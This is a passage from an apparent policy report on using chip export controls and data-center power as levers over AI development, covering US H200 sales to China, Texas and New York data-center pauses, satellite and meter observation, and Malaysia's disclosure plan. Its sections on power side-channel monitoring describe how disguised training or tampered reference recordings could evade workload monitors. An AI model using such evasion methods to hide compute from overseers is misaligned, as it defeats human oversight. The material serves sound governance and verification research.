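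Officials had several reasons to relent. NVIDIA's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for months, arguing that the controls helped NVIDIA's Chinese competitors. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, some officials had come to a similar view and thought that selling the H200 while withholding newer chips could slow China's push to make its own. The tariff also gave the Treasury a share of each sale. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, defended the policy as a way to strengthen "the American technology ecosystem."

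Washington approved ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but Beijing then restricted imports to encourage the use of domestic processors. By November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were held up in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. At about 1.25 kW per chip, a reasonable figure for that generation, the chips in Hong Kong would need roughly 750 MW.

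On November 16 the US administration also tightened its policy again, increasing its scrutiny of chip exports to several countries and limiting sales to foreign data centers that planned to give Chinese companies remote access, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The next day NVIDIA said it was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the quarter ending October 25. The company didn't explain the halt, so it isn't clear whether American pressure, Chinese restrictions or its own troubles caused it.

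The United States had the legal authority to refuse these sales throughout, so the reversals came from changes in political will. Commercial and diplomatic interests could override a security control within months. The government was firmer about the newest chips, and Trump never agreed to NVIDIA's request to sell Blackwell accelerators to China. A Chinese company planning a data center could therefore reasonably expect the rules on older chips to loosen, which weakens the threat of withholding those chips, but it had less reason to expect looser rules on the newest ones.

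If BIS wrongly refuses a chip export licence, it can grant one later, though the buyer will have lost time. But chips are durable, so those already delivered keep running even if BIS later regrets approving the sale.

### Texas: emergency cuts and a pause

Texas Senate Bill 6 (SB 6), which became law in 2025, requires large users applying to join the state's grid to accept being cut off in an emergency, prove that they control a site, pay for most of the grid upgrades they need and disclose duplicate connection requests elsewhere in the state (Kern, 2026, *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze*). The law is about grid reliability and who pays for new equipment. The emergencies it covers are power shortages, and AI safety is not among its stated purposes.

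The state went further on August 3, 2026, when Governor Greg Abbott paused new data center connections until regulators had audited the projects. Large users had asked ERCOT for 474 GW, more than five times the state's record demand, and about 90% of the requests came from data centers. In his letter, quoted in Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026), Abbott wrote that his top priority was "to protect Texans' safety and quality of life." He also mentioned affordable energy, a reliable grid, water and "Texas values," but not risks from AI systems.

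The pause applied to every data center in ERCOT's queue, whether for AI, cryptocurrency or cloud storage, according to The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). It may not have covered sites in about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region or sites with no grid connection. ERCOT also postponed "Batch Zero," its first joint study of how much power it could allot to each large project. To join the study, most developers had been required to post security of $50,000 per megawatt by July 24, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). For a 1 GW site, that is $50 million, less than one week's depreciation on its hardware. That deposit may remove speculative projects from the queue, but it won't deter a developer with money and a customer.

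Abbott added a condition to the pause that ERCOT would deny a connection to any project that failed to meet the audit's disclosure requirements. The audit had more than 250 questions, including some about ownership and controlling interests. Texas had previously struggled to get data centers to report their water use, but by early December 95% of the projects had answered, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). This is good evidence that developers will give a government information when their grid connection depends on it, but weaker evidence that they would accept costly limits on their AI work, since a survey costs little to complete.

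The pause was hard to carry out. On September 21, Abbott also told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), which issues air and stormwater permits, to stop approving data center projects. Kern describes a report by two advocacy groups which found that, days later, the agency sent out preliminary approvals for three gas power projects that would serve data centers. Abbott's press secretary denied that the agency had approved any permits. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that the TCEQ said it suspended the permits that had gone through despite the pause, then shut down its automated filing system and made applicants submit paper forms.

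On November 3, Abbott lost reelection to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a stricter moratorium. The TCEQ resumed normal reviews on November 16, after Abbott's office told it that ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts. SpaceX then received a permit for a $24 billion data center project, apparently the first issued after the freeze, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. In early December, ERCOT still had not finished its full audit, which it planned to complete by December 10 and discuss with the state's utility commission on December 17.

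Construction had continued in the meantime. Oracle had already delivered six of the eight buildings at its AI campus in Abilene, with a capacity of 618 MW by Epoch AI's conversion. Epoch AI estimates that the other two came online around November 1, three months into the pause on new connections, though Oracle hasn't confirmed this.

Hinojosa takes office on January 19, 2027, and has said she wants to halt new data center projects until the legislature passes laws to protect residents. She says she is concerned that data centers have moved into mostly rural communities without adequate rules, according to The Korea Times' *Texas governor-elect says state will have laws to shield citizens* (2026). She doesn't think she can stop projects that already have approval, according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*. If so, her moratorium would also limit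 new data centers and leave existing ones running.

### New York: a one-year moratorium

On July 14, 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the country's first statewide data center moratorium, which lasts up to one year. Her order covers facilities that can use at least 50 MW and stops the state's environmental agency from processing their discretionary permits until another agency completes a study of data centers' environmental effects. According to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), the order doesn't affect permits from local governments and exempts applications that the state had already judged complete.

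The state legislature had passed a broader bill in June, with some requirements starting at 1 MW. Hochul had neither signed nor vetoed it by late November and had until the end of the year to decide, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026).

Hochul's stated reasons resembled Abbott's. *New York State E.O. 62* (ISOC LIVE, 2026) summarizes the order's concerns as water, electricity demand, the cost of unneeded grid equipment, pollution and noise. AI safety was not among them. *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* (WXXI News, 2026) reports that she addressed AI safety separately the same day by announcing a new state office. The office would first look at regulating advanced AI, including a way for developers to report critical safety incidents. Hochul could have made reporting to that office a condition of a data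 center permit, but she chose to keep the two policies separate.

The only exemptions based on use were in Hochul's order, which excluded facilities used mainly for research, education, manufacturing or medical care, and named Empire AI, a state-backed academic computing consortium. So a state can distinguish between data centers by purpose when it issues permits, although these categories are much coarser than a distinction between safe and dangerous AI models.

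Political will also shifted quickly in New York, toward restriction. In May, Governor Hochul ruled out a "flat-out moratorium" on data centers. By August she had changed her position, and a Siena University poll found that voters supported her moratorium two to one, according to WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026). Another 127 American jurisdictions had similar moratoriums by then, mostly because of energy costs, according to Korolov's *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (2026).

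This support may not carry over to AI safety. A developer that pays for its own power plant and recycles its water answers most of the public's complaints without changing its models. A refusal based on the dangers of an AI model would also be easy to challenge in court, because an environmental agency generally has to justify a refusal by the factors it must consider under its statute, such as air and water quality.

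The federal government came closer to linking site access with AI oversight in January 2025, when President Joe Biden ordered agencies to offer federal sites for AI data centers and to require developers there to evaluate the national security implications of their models. President Donald Trump revoked the order in July 2025.

### Power as an off-switch

Supporters of the energy lever sometimes describe power as an off-switch for a dangerous AI system. The switch exists, but an order to the utility won't stop the computers at a site with enough backup generators. A large diesel generator burns roughly 0.07 gallons per kilowatt-hour, so a 1 GW site with full backup would use:

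1,000,000 kW × 0.07 gallons per kWh = 70,000 gallons an hour

That is almost 1.7 million gallons a day, or about 187 loads in tanker trucks that carry 9,000 gallons each. With two days of fuel on site, the data center could keep computing for that long after the utility disconnected it, but it would then need very conspicuous deliveries. Backup diesel therefore delays a shutdown but can't easily keep the data center running through a long disconnection. Gas turbines with their own pipeline could run much longer.

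When power is short, a data center that switches to backup diesel generators does what the grid operator needs, because it stops drawing power from the grid. The same switch would defeat an order meant to stop an AI model, because the computers keep running. Laws such as SB 6 therefore give grid operators practice in taking data centers off the grid, but not in stopping their computers.

A shutdown could harm people who have nothing to do with the dangerous system. Large cloud facilities that run AI models may also support hospital records, bank payments and emergency services. Suppose these services account for 5% of the load at a 1 GW site. Opening the main breaker would cut off their 50 MW along with the other 950 MW. Some of the services could switch to another data center, but a government acting in a hurry wouldn't know which ones.

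Supporters reply that governments and operators can settle most of this beforehand in a curtailment plan. Google has already agreed with American utilities to cut up to 1 GW of data center demand at critical times. An AI version would add *workload classification*, in which the operator sorts its computing into work that can stop at once, work that can wait and work that has to continue. Training a model can usually stop at once, because developers save copies of the model's state along the way and would lose only the work done since the last copy. Running a model for a hospital may have to continue.

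With such a plan, the operator of the example site could put the essential 50 MW on separate circuits and shut off the other 950 MW, which is enough to run about 357,000 Blackwell accelerators. The operator could also reduce the load in steps, which is safer for the grid than losing a gigawatt at once.

This would reduce the harm considerably, but only if the site's wiring matched the classification. Cloud companies often move work between servers, so an essential service may not stay in one hall. Operators would also have a reason to classify as much work as possible as essential, so someone would have to check their claims.

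Getting operators to agree to these terms is difficult even for ordinary grid management. In Illinois, negotiations over a data center bill broke down late in 2026. The disputed points included how flexible data centers' demand should be and whether the centers could run backup diesel generators around the clock, according to CBS News' *Data center inaction* (2026). An agreement made for power shortages also wouldn't authorize cutting power because of a dangerous model. The contract or the law would need to define that kind of emergency and name the official who could declare it.

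## Whether use can be observed

A government can enforce a condition on AI development only if it can tell when a developer breaks it. To do that, it needs to know whether a data center exists, how much compute it holds, who uses it and what they use it for. Power use and site activity are strong evidence that a large facility exists, but they reveal much less about who uses it and for what. Chip records are best at showing how many accelerators a company sold and to whom, but they go out of date when someone resells or moves the hardware.

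| Question | Power and site evidence | Chip evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a facility? | Satellite and thermal images, permits and grid applications reveal most very large sites | Sales and customs records may show a buyer and a country without showing the site |
| How much compute does it hold? | Peak power fits a wide range of chip counts | Sales records give the model and number of chips delivered |
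| Who uses it? | The utility knows its own customer, who may be a landlord | Sellers and cloud companies can check their customers |
| What for? | Fast measurements of current may distinguish training from other work | A licence application states the intended use |

### Finding a large site

A large AI data center needs a lot of cooling equipment, usually outdoors. Analysts at Epoch AI look for this equipment in satellite images, along with rows of backup generators and a substation. The combination distinguishes data centers from warehouses and factories. When the analysts knew only that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and compared the buildings there with an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. Free satellite images show when builders clear land and finish roofs. Commercial images can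 show individual fans on the cooling units, and thermal images from drones help show when a building is running.

None of this needs the owner's consent, and satellites can also observe sites in other countries. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a November 2026 report on Huawei's Horinger data center in China. Epoch AI argues in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* that chillers big enough to protect billions of dollars of equipment are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues found examples of underground data centers, but as of 2024 nobody had demonstrated one for an AI supercomputer.

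There are also few enough very large sites to monitor. Sastry and colleagues cited an estimate of about 140 data centers above 100 MW in 2023. Smaller sites are easier to miss, and Epoch AI says those it has not found could add up to a significant amount of compute. Some large buildings are also hard to assess. Amazon's standard design, for example, has no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips.

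Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 78%. The database concentrates on large, recent sites and on the United States, so the capacity it misses isn't necessarily hidden. A government with more analysts and access to unpublished grid applications should be able to find a larger share of the capacity in its own country. The Federation of American Scientists notes in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* that Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyze the images. Others may therefore find the work hard to copy.

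The utility has no meter reading for power that a site generates and uses itself, so officials lose the continuous record of how much power the site uses, unless they get it from the operator or estimate it from gas deliveries. They can still find the site, because gas turbines show up in satellite images and the application for their air permit often includes blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name.

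### From megawatts to chips

Once Epoch AI's analysts have found a site, they estimate its power from the cooling equipment. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products, predicts the capacity of each unit from features such as its floor area and the number and size of its fans. They then calculate:

computing equipment power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

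total site power = computing equipment power × facility efficiency figure

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. The efficiency figure is the 1.2 or 1.4 used earlier. At Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and used the model to estimate the towers' capacity at 210.5 MW. The water flow listed in a permit, 144,480 gallons per minute, converts to about 212 MW.

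That match is unusually close. Where Epoch AI had some other reference value, the model's predictions fell between 77% and 118% of it. But its analysts had adjusted the model using the same data, so errors at new sites could be larger. More broadly, they estimate that a figure for computing equipment power will be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For an estimate of 100 MW, the 80% range is about 71 to 140 MW.

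Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW for a building far too small to use that much. Independent sources help catch such mistakes. For the Abilene campus in Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW.

A utility meter would remove most of this uncertainty about power, but not the uncertainty about chips. Suppose a meter shows that a site peaks at 50 MW. Running the earlier formula in reverse gives the number of accelerators that would explain the reading:

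possible accelerators = metered power ÷ site power per accelerator at the load they are running

The table is for a site that runs only one kind of accelerator. Its last column is for the case where the average accelerator, including its share of the overhead, is drawing 60% of its maximum power when the site's power use peaks.

| Accelerator | Site power at full load | Count if all run at full load | Count if they average 60% |
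|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 1.25 kW | 40,000 | about 66,700 |
| Blackwell | 2.66 kW | about 18,800 | about 31,300 |
| Vera Rubin, lower setting | 4.21 kW | about 11,900 | about 19,800 |
| Vera Rubin, higher setting | 5.10 kW | about 9,800 | about 16,300 |

The same power reading could come from anywhere between 9,800 and 66,700 accelerators. Knowing the chip model narrows the range considerably, but an official would still need to know how hard the chips were working and how efficient the building was. If the building also contains ordinary cloud servers, as most data centers do, the number of accelerators could be much lower than any in the table.

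Even a perfect chip count would reveal little about compute unless the chip model were also known. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has 237 MW of computing equipment with the performance of 199,000 H100s. It projects 395 MW and the equivalent of 904,000 H100s by the third quarter of 2028. Power would grow by a factor of 1.7 and compute by a factor of 4.5, so someone measuring only electricity use would miss most of the increase in compute.

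Chip records provide more direct evidence. A seller knows how many chips of each model it delivered, and the data sheets list their peak performance. Epoch AI trusts estimates based on a known chip count more than those based on cooling, but it can rarely get the count. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry of AI chips, which could provide the count if owners reported every transfer. Location checks built into the chips would help keep a registry accurate between inspections, but they wouldn't show who was using a chip over a network.

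### Who is using the computers

In *colocation*, one company provides the building, power and cooling, and its customers install their own computers there. The utility's customer is the landlord. Even if the landlord meters each tenant for billing, the tenant may be a cloud company that rents out its machines to others. An investigator could need private records from the utility, the landlord and the cloud company to trace electricity use from a substation to an AI developer.

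Who uses a site can be unclear even when its owner is a well-known company. Epoch AI lists Google as the owner of the Omaha chips but Google DeepMind as only a "speculative" user. AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute from larger cloud companies, and the parties often don't disclose which data center a deal covers.

Export controls are a better starting point for observing use because the seller must deal with a named buyer. The United States has extended the required checks to the buyer's own customers. Its January 2026 rule in the Federal Register requires licence applicants to list remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered there. Under the November rule, suppliers must also ask whether a foreign data center's customers include companies from China or other restricted countries, according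 to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). If the data center can't or won't answer, the supplier must treat that as a warning sign and, according to National Law Review, resolve the problem before proceeding.

These checks produce information about users that power meters can't. But they depend on statements passed from the customer to the data center to the supplier, and all three have commercial reasons not to examine those statements closely. The checks also cover only hardware subject to US law. A data center full of Chinese accelerators uses just as much power, but its owner doesn't have to answer BIS's questions.

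### What the power signal shows about the work

Safety rules for AI developers would often need to distinguish *training*, which creates or changes a model, from *inference*, which runs a finished one. Customs records can't show which of these a chip is used for. A licence application can include the intended use, but the exporter can't directly see what the chips do later. Researchers have therefore begun to test whether electrical measurements can reveal how chips are being used.

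Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200. They made 930 five-second recordings at 10 million samples per second. The recordings covered 17 language models, in training and inference, and 25 conditions with no AI work, including an idle chip. A classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, first separated AI work from everything else, then training from inference. It was right 97% of the time on language models that weren't in its training data.

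The most recognizable part of training was the optimizer update, when the chip changes the model's internal values. Memory speed limits this step, so the chip draws less power than in the calculations before it, and inference has no equivalent step. Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. They tested a classifier on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It detected at least 99% of training under three of the disguises and between 48% and 88% under the fourth. An additional rule raised the lowest result to at least 98%. The disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69%.

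These are impressive results for a single chip under laboratory conditions, but 97% accuracy isn't enough for continuous monitoring. A day contains 17,280 five-second periods. If 3% of the classifications were wrong, an inspector would get more than 500 wrong answers a day from each accelerator. A working system would have to combine classifications from many periods before it raised an alarm.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, detected undeclared training by recording the operator's declared work, inference and idling, and flagging anything that didn't resemble it, rather than by teaching a program what forbidden training looks like. An alarm required three suspicious readings out of five in a row. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, the method flagged at least 99.9% of the periods that contained training. It also found all 188 episodes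 of training hidden among declared inference in a continuous test, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

The monitor's reliability depends heavily on the reference recording. When Kimpson left idling out of it, the monitor was in alarm 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, so an inspector would notice the mistake. But if the operator had tampered with the recording, the monitor could miss training with no visible sign of trouble. All the AI work also used one very small model, with 168 million parameters (the values that training adjusts).

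Scaling up would be difficult too. One alarm in 8.8 hours is too few to establish a reliable rate, but at that rate, a 1 GW site with 376,000 Blackwell accelerators, each with its own sensor, would produce about 43,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could monitor a random sample or count an alarm only if it appears on many chips at once. Either way, they would need access to the machines, which a distant exporter doesn't have.

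A meter at the site's main power connection would be much easier to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates what it would record. When thousands of accelerators train one model, they alternate between calculating together and exchanging results. Power rises during calculation and falls during the exchange, about once a second. Slow components and temperature make this rhythm drift, so the paper uses a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as its frequency changes. A simpler test for a fixed rhythm caught 98% of simulated training runs when the rhythm was perfectly steady, but only 23% when it drifted moderately.

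Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter had to take at least two readings a second, so a typical billing meter, which stores a total every 15 minutes or so, would not work. The strongest disguise they tested hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but over a whole day the method still caught at least 87% of those runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93 to 267%, which would make hiding a large run very expensive.

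The evidence comes from a model of a data center, though, and nobody has yet repeated the test at a real one. The method detects a regular rhythm, so other equipment that cycles at a similar rate can cause false alarms. Grid operators also have good reasons to want these power swings smoothed, which weakens the signal an inspector needs. At a colocation site, a correct alarm would show that someone was training a model, but not which tenant.

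Total energy use is much less informative than these rapid variations. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that total energy use puts only a loose limit on how much undeclared computation a machine could have done. They found a far tighter limit when inspectors can also make other checks, such as re-running the declared work.

Power measurements may become a practical way to check a rule such as "no large training runs at this site." They can't show whether a developer tested its model for dangerous abilities before training the next one. To check that, an inspector would need access to the developer's records, staff or model.

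### Small loads and divided training runs

The two levers also apply at very different scales. The November US rule covers foreign data centers that give restricted companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so:

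12,000,000 ÷ (1,979 × 8) ≈ 758 accelerators

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a figure of about 750 H100s or H200s. At 1.25 kW each, these chips need about 0.94 MW, less than a thousandth of the load at a 1 GW site.

Grid rules usually have much higher thresholds. Texas's SB 6 generally applies to new loads of 75 MW or more, and New York's moratorium applies to facilities that can use at least 50 MW. A 49 MW data center in New York could avoid the moratorium and still hold about 39,000 H200s, more than 50 times the number needed to reach the US remote-access threshold. The New York legislature's broader bill would start some requirements at 1 MW, so a power rule can operate at the scale of the chip rule, but it would then also cover many ordinary data centers that have nothing to do with advanced AI.

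The gap will widen as chips improve, because a fixed threshold in megawatts, unlike one in TPP, will correspond to more compute. By Epoch AI's estimate for Omaha, equipment with the computing power of 750 H100s needs about 0.9 MW now and would need about 0.33 MW in 2028.

Grid rules set these high thresholds because a 1 MW customer rarely endangers the network. The thresholds may still be low enough for a government worried about the largest training runs, because a developer that uses hundreds of megawatts for one model will have trouble staying below 50 MW unless it divides the work among many sites.

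Sastry and colleagues noted that AI clusters are usually in one place because accelerators lose efficiency when they exchange data over long distances. If developers reduce that loss, they can spread one training run over several sites. A 1 GW run divided equally among ten sites would use 100 MW at each, and each site would still be large enough to see from above and to fall under the Texas and New York rules. Divided among 25 sites, the run would use 40 MW at each, which is below both states' thresholds and in the range where Epoch AI is more likely to miss a building.

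Someone could find all of those sites and still not know that they were being used for the same model. Satellite images don't show which computers are exchanging data, and each utility measures only its own customers. The US remote-access rule adds together the capacity of "linked data centers" that share computing resources or workloads, which is a better way to count. To enforce the rule, someone still has to discover the link, most likely from network contracts, customer records or a person who worked on the project.

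### Malaysia's plan to collect both records

Malaysia could become the first large test of using chip and power records together. In November 2026, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced that data centers would have to disclose how many GPUs they imported and how much electricity they used. They would also have to identify their locations, operators and largest cloud customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*. The government wants to monitor each site throughout its life instead of checking it only before approval. It had approved 117 data center projects, and 55 were already operating.

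The main aim of observing use is to detect diversion. Johari acknowledged that some companies had imported GPUs legally and then sent them abroad. Malaysia has placed extra requirements on exports of high-performance US AI chips since July 2025, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). Exports are hard to police without a record of imports. The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reported that Johari told Parliament on December 1, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," and said he had asked the United States for a list of the buyers.

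Malaysia had approved more than a hundred data centers and has authority over the buildings, the power connections and the customs posts, but it needs another country's sales records to find out who brought in the chips. Its trade ministry also lacked details about the data centers' customers in China. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research quoted by The Jakarta Post, called this understandable because operators had never had to disclose such information and most had signed confidentiality agreements. He also said that colocation companies may know little about who ultimately uses the computers in their buildings.

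The planned law would fill some of these gaps. According to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), the government expects to bring the bill to Parliament in 2027, and only GPUs under US export controls would need disclosure. The disclosed GPU figures would therefore be hard to compare with electricity meter readings, which cover everything in the building.

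Suppose a site's power use peaks at 50 MW and its operator has declared 10,000 Blackwell accelerators. At full load, those chips would use 26.6 MW, and the other 23.4 MW could be going to ordinary servers or to AI chips that the operator didn't have to declare. If only 5,000 of the declared chips were still there, they would use 13.3 MW, and other equipment would account for the remaining 36.7 MW. An official who doesn't know what else is in the building couldn't tell these situations apart. Requiring operators to list all their major computing equipment would make it much more useful to compare a site's power use with its declared chips, though it would mean more paperwork for companies with no controlled chips.

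Another part of the plan would make operators pay for all the power they reserve, so a company that reserves 100 MW and uses 50 MW would pay for the full 100 MW. The government wants to discourage companies from holding capacity they don't yet need. As a side effect, the amount a company reserves would become better evidence of what it expects to run.

### How much one record can check the other

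Chip and power records are more useful together, but mostly for finding large discrepancies. Chip records show which model a site should have, so an official can use one row of the earlier table instead of all four. The official can then use power meter readings to calculate the maximum number of those chips that could be running. If a company has imported 20,000 Blackwell accelerators for a site that has never drawn more than 10 MW, fewer than 3,800 of them can have run there at full load at the same time. The others may have left the country, or they may be idle or waiting for a building, since months can pass between delivery and use.

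Smaller losses are harder to detect. If an official's estimate of the power that each chip uses could be too high or too low by a factor of *f*, a shortfall in power could be ordinary error unless it is larger than:

share of chips missing = 1 − 1 ÷ *f*

With Epoch AI's factor of 1.4, up to 29% of the 20,000 chips, or about 5,700, could be missing without a clear discrepancy. A good meter and full details of the equipment might reduce the factor to 1.1, but about 1,800 chips could still be missing. That many Blackwells have far more computing power than the 750 H100s at which the US remote-access rule begins to apply. Comparing records can therefore reveal that a large share of a site's chips never arrived, but it can't reliably enforce a limit of 750 accelerators.

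The comparison works best when the records come from different sources. Epoch AI often has to infer which chips a site contains from estimates of what its owner has bought, so its chip count for the site depends partly on those estimates and can't serve as an independent check on sales. In Malaysia, the operator would report both its GPU count and its electricity use. The government could check the electricity figure with the utility, but would need customs records or the American buyer list to check the GPU count.

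Worldwide totals can be useful even when site-by-site comparisons are not. Epoch AI got its 45% coverage figure by comparing the compute at the sites it had found with its estimate of all AI chip sales. It needed the sales data to estimate how much its map of data centers was missing, and it needed the map because the sales data didn't give the location of most chips. The comparison is still rough, as the wide confidence interval shows.

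Tom's Hardware argues that reliable verification in Malaysia would need physical inventories or another way to track individual chips. Power data could help inspectors decide which of the country's 55 operating sites to visit first, and serial numbers would let them compare the chips in the racks with the ones the seller shipped. Johari has said that Malaysia would tell American officials, if asked, which facilities house particular GPUs, but has not said whether the law would require serial numbers or allow on-site inspections.

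## What can stand in for grid power or for controlled chips

Withholding power or chips achieves little if users can replace them. A substitute's usefulness depends on how much it can supply, how soon, at what extra cost, and whether the same government controls it. For example, gas turbines might replace all the power a utility refuses to supply, but if they need a permit from the same state, the state still has leverage. Delays matter because accelerators lose value quickly.

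### Power plants at the data center

Connecting an American data center to the grid can now take as long as seven years, according to *Bypassing the Grid*, a February 2026 study by Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects. Cleanview found 46 planned US data centers whose developers intended to supply their own power, with a combined capacity of about 56 GW, or roughly 30% of all planned US data center capacity. An updated edition of the study raised the totals to 59 data centers and about 90 GW.

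Only about 2 GW of this capacity was operating in mid-2026, and xAI's two sites near Memphis accounted for 1.5 GW of that. Roughly 1% of the 90 GW was under construction, 36% had permits, and 60% consisted of announcements and early plans. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* projects about 3 GW by the end of 2026 and between 5 and 13 GW a year later, depending on how many projects run late. Goldman Sachs estimated that on-site plants could meet a quarter to a third of the growth in data center demand through 2030, according to CoStar's *Batteries, on-site power plants may accelerate launch of new data centers* (2026), so the rest would still need the grid.

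About three quarters of the generating equipment that Cleanview could identify runs on natural gas. Large turbines are backlogged, so developers are buying whatever they can get sooner, including truck-mounted generators, piston engines, refurbished turbines from industrial plants and *aeroderivative* turbines, which are adapted from aircraft engines. One developer placed a $1.25 billion order with Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power generation product. Used machines are already built, so they arrive quickly but are limited in number. New small turbines and engines can add more capacity, but over a longer period.

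Vantage Data Centers used this approach in Virginia after the local utility said connecting the company's data center would take many years. Vantage trucked in eight gas turbines, which have supplied all the site's power since September 2025. It plans to connect to the grid eventually.

Small gas plants are less efficient than large ones, but developers can afford the extra cost. Thomas estimates that an AI data center earns $10 to 12 billion a year per gigawatt. If on-site power cost $120 per MWh, twice the illustrative grid price of $60, a 1 GW site would pay an extra $526 million a year. If making its own power let the site open a year earlier, it would earn at least $10 billion in that year. About $5 billion of that would go to hardware, buildings and power at the grid price, and the rest would cover the extra cost of on-site power for more than nine years. This assumes that customers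 are waiting for the capacity, which isn't true of every announced project. Fermi America's Project Matador in Texas, advertised as a huge private power grid, had shown no visible construction activity for months because the company had no tenant.

Another option is fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it, so they emit much less of the pollution that air permits limit. The fuel cell maker Bloom Energy has a 14% share of the projects Thomas tracks, largely because of one deal to supply an Oracle site in New Mexico. But most fuel cells at data centers run on natural gas, so, like turbines, they need a pipeline.

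Solar panels with batteries would not need the pipeline, but they need far more land. If panels in a sunny region average 25% of their rated output over the year, a constant 1 GW load requires at least 4 GW of panels. Running the site through a 14-hour night takes 14 GWh of batteries. At six acres per megawatt, the panels would cover about 24,000 acres, or 38 square miles, and the site would still need backup for cloudy weeks.

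For off-grid solar, cost is less of an obstacle than land. *Fast, Scalable, Clean, and Cheap Enough* (Baranko, Campbell et al., 2024) estimates that an off-grid system getting 90% of its energy from solar would cost about $109 per MWh, compared with $86 for large gas turbines. A 1 GW site would pay about $430 million a year more at $109 than at $60, raising its total annual cost by 9%. Even so, Cleanview found that virtually none of the developers planned to build renewables in the short term, although many mentioned them in press releases. Many sites will still have batteries, which S&P Global says can smooth the rapid power swings of AI training and reduce reliance on diesel backup.

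### Permits that remain

Leaving the grid takes a developer out of the utility's control, but it still needs approvals from government.

| On-site source | Air permit | Fuel | Land for 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines and engines, new or used | Needed | Gas pipeline, which may need separate approval | Small |
| Gas fuel cells | Often needed, but emissions are lower | Gas pipeline, which may need separate approval | Small |
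| Solar panels and batteries | Needed only for backup generators | None, apart from backup | About 24,000 acres |

Permits have already delayed large projects. New Mexico blocked a planned gas pipeline for a 2.45 GW power plant at one of OpenAI and Oracle's data center sites, and Thomas expects the site to miss its 2027 opening date. In New Jersey, the cloud company Nebius has struggled to get an air permit for a 400 MW gas plant. Nebius owes Microsoft computing capacity in nine installments under a $17.4 billion contract, and seven of them depend on that plant.

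On-site generation can give a state more discretion than a grid connection would. A utility has a duty to serve, while an environmental agency can refuse a permit if a plant does not meet legal standards. In an emergency, officials could also stop a gas plant by closing its pipeline, because few sites store enough gas to run for long. Once built, a solar site with batteries has no fuel supply to cut off, so the government would have to order the operator to shut it down or physically enter the site.

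Computers in orbit would need no grid connection or building permit. So far, companies have run only small tests. The American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one NVIDIA H100 in November 2025, and Google planned to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027. Putting a gigawatt of computing capacity in orbit would take an enormous number of launches, and the operator would still need launch and radio licences from a national government.

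### Where China's computing power comes from

China offers the best evidence on substitutes for controlled chips, because the United States has restricted China's chip purchases since 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated in April 2026 that Chinese companies could use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (H100e), a unit equal to the peak computing speed of one NVIDIA H100. The 90% range was 1.8 to 4.8 million.

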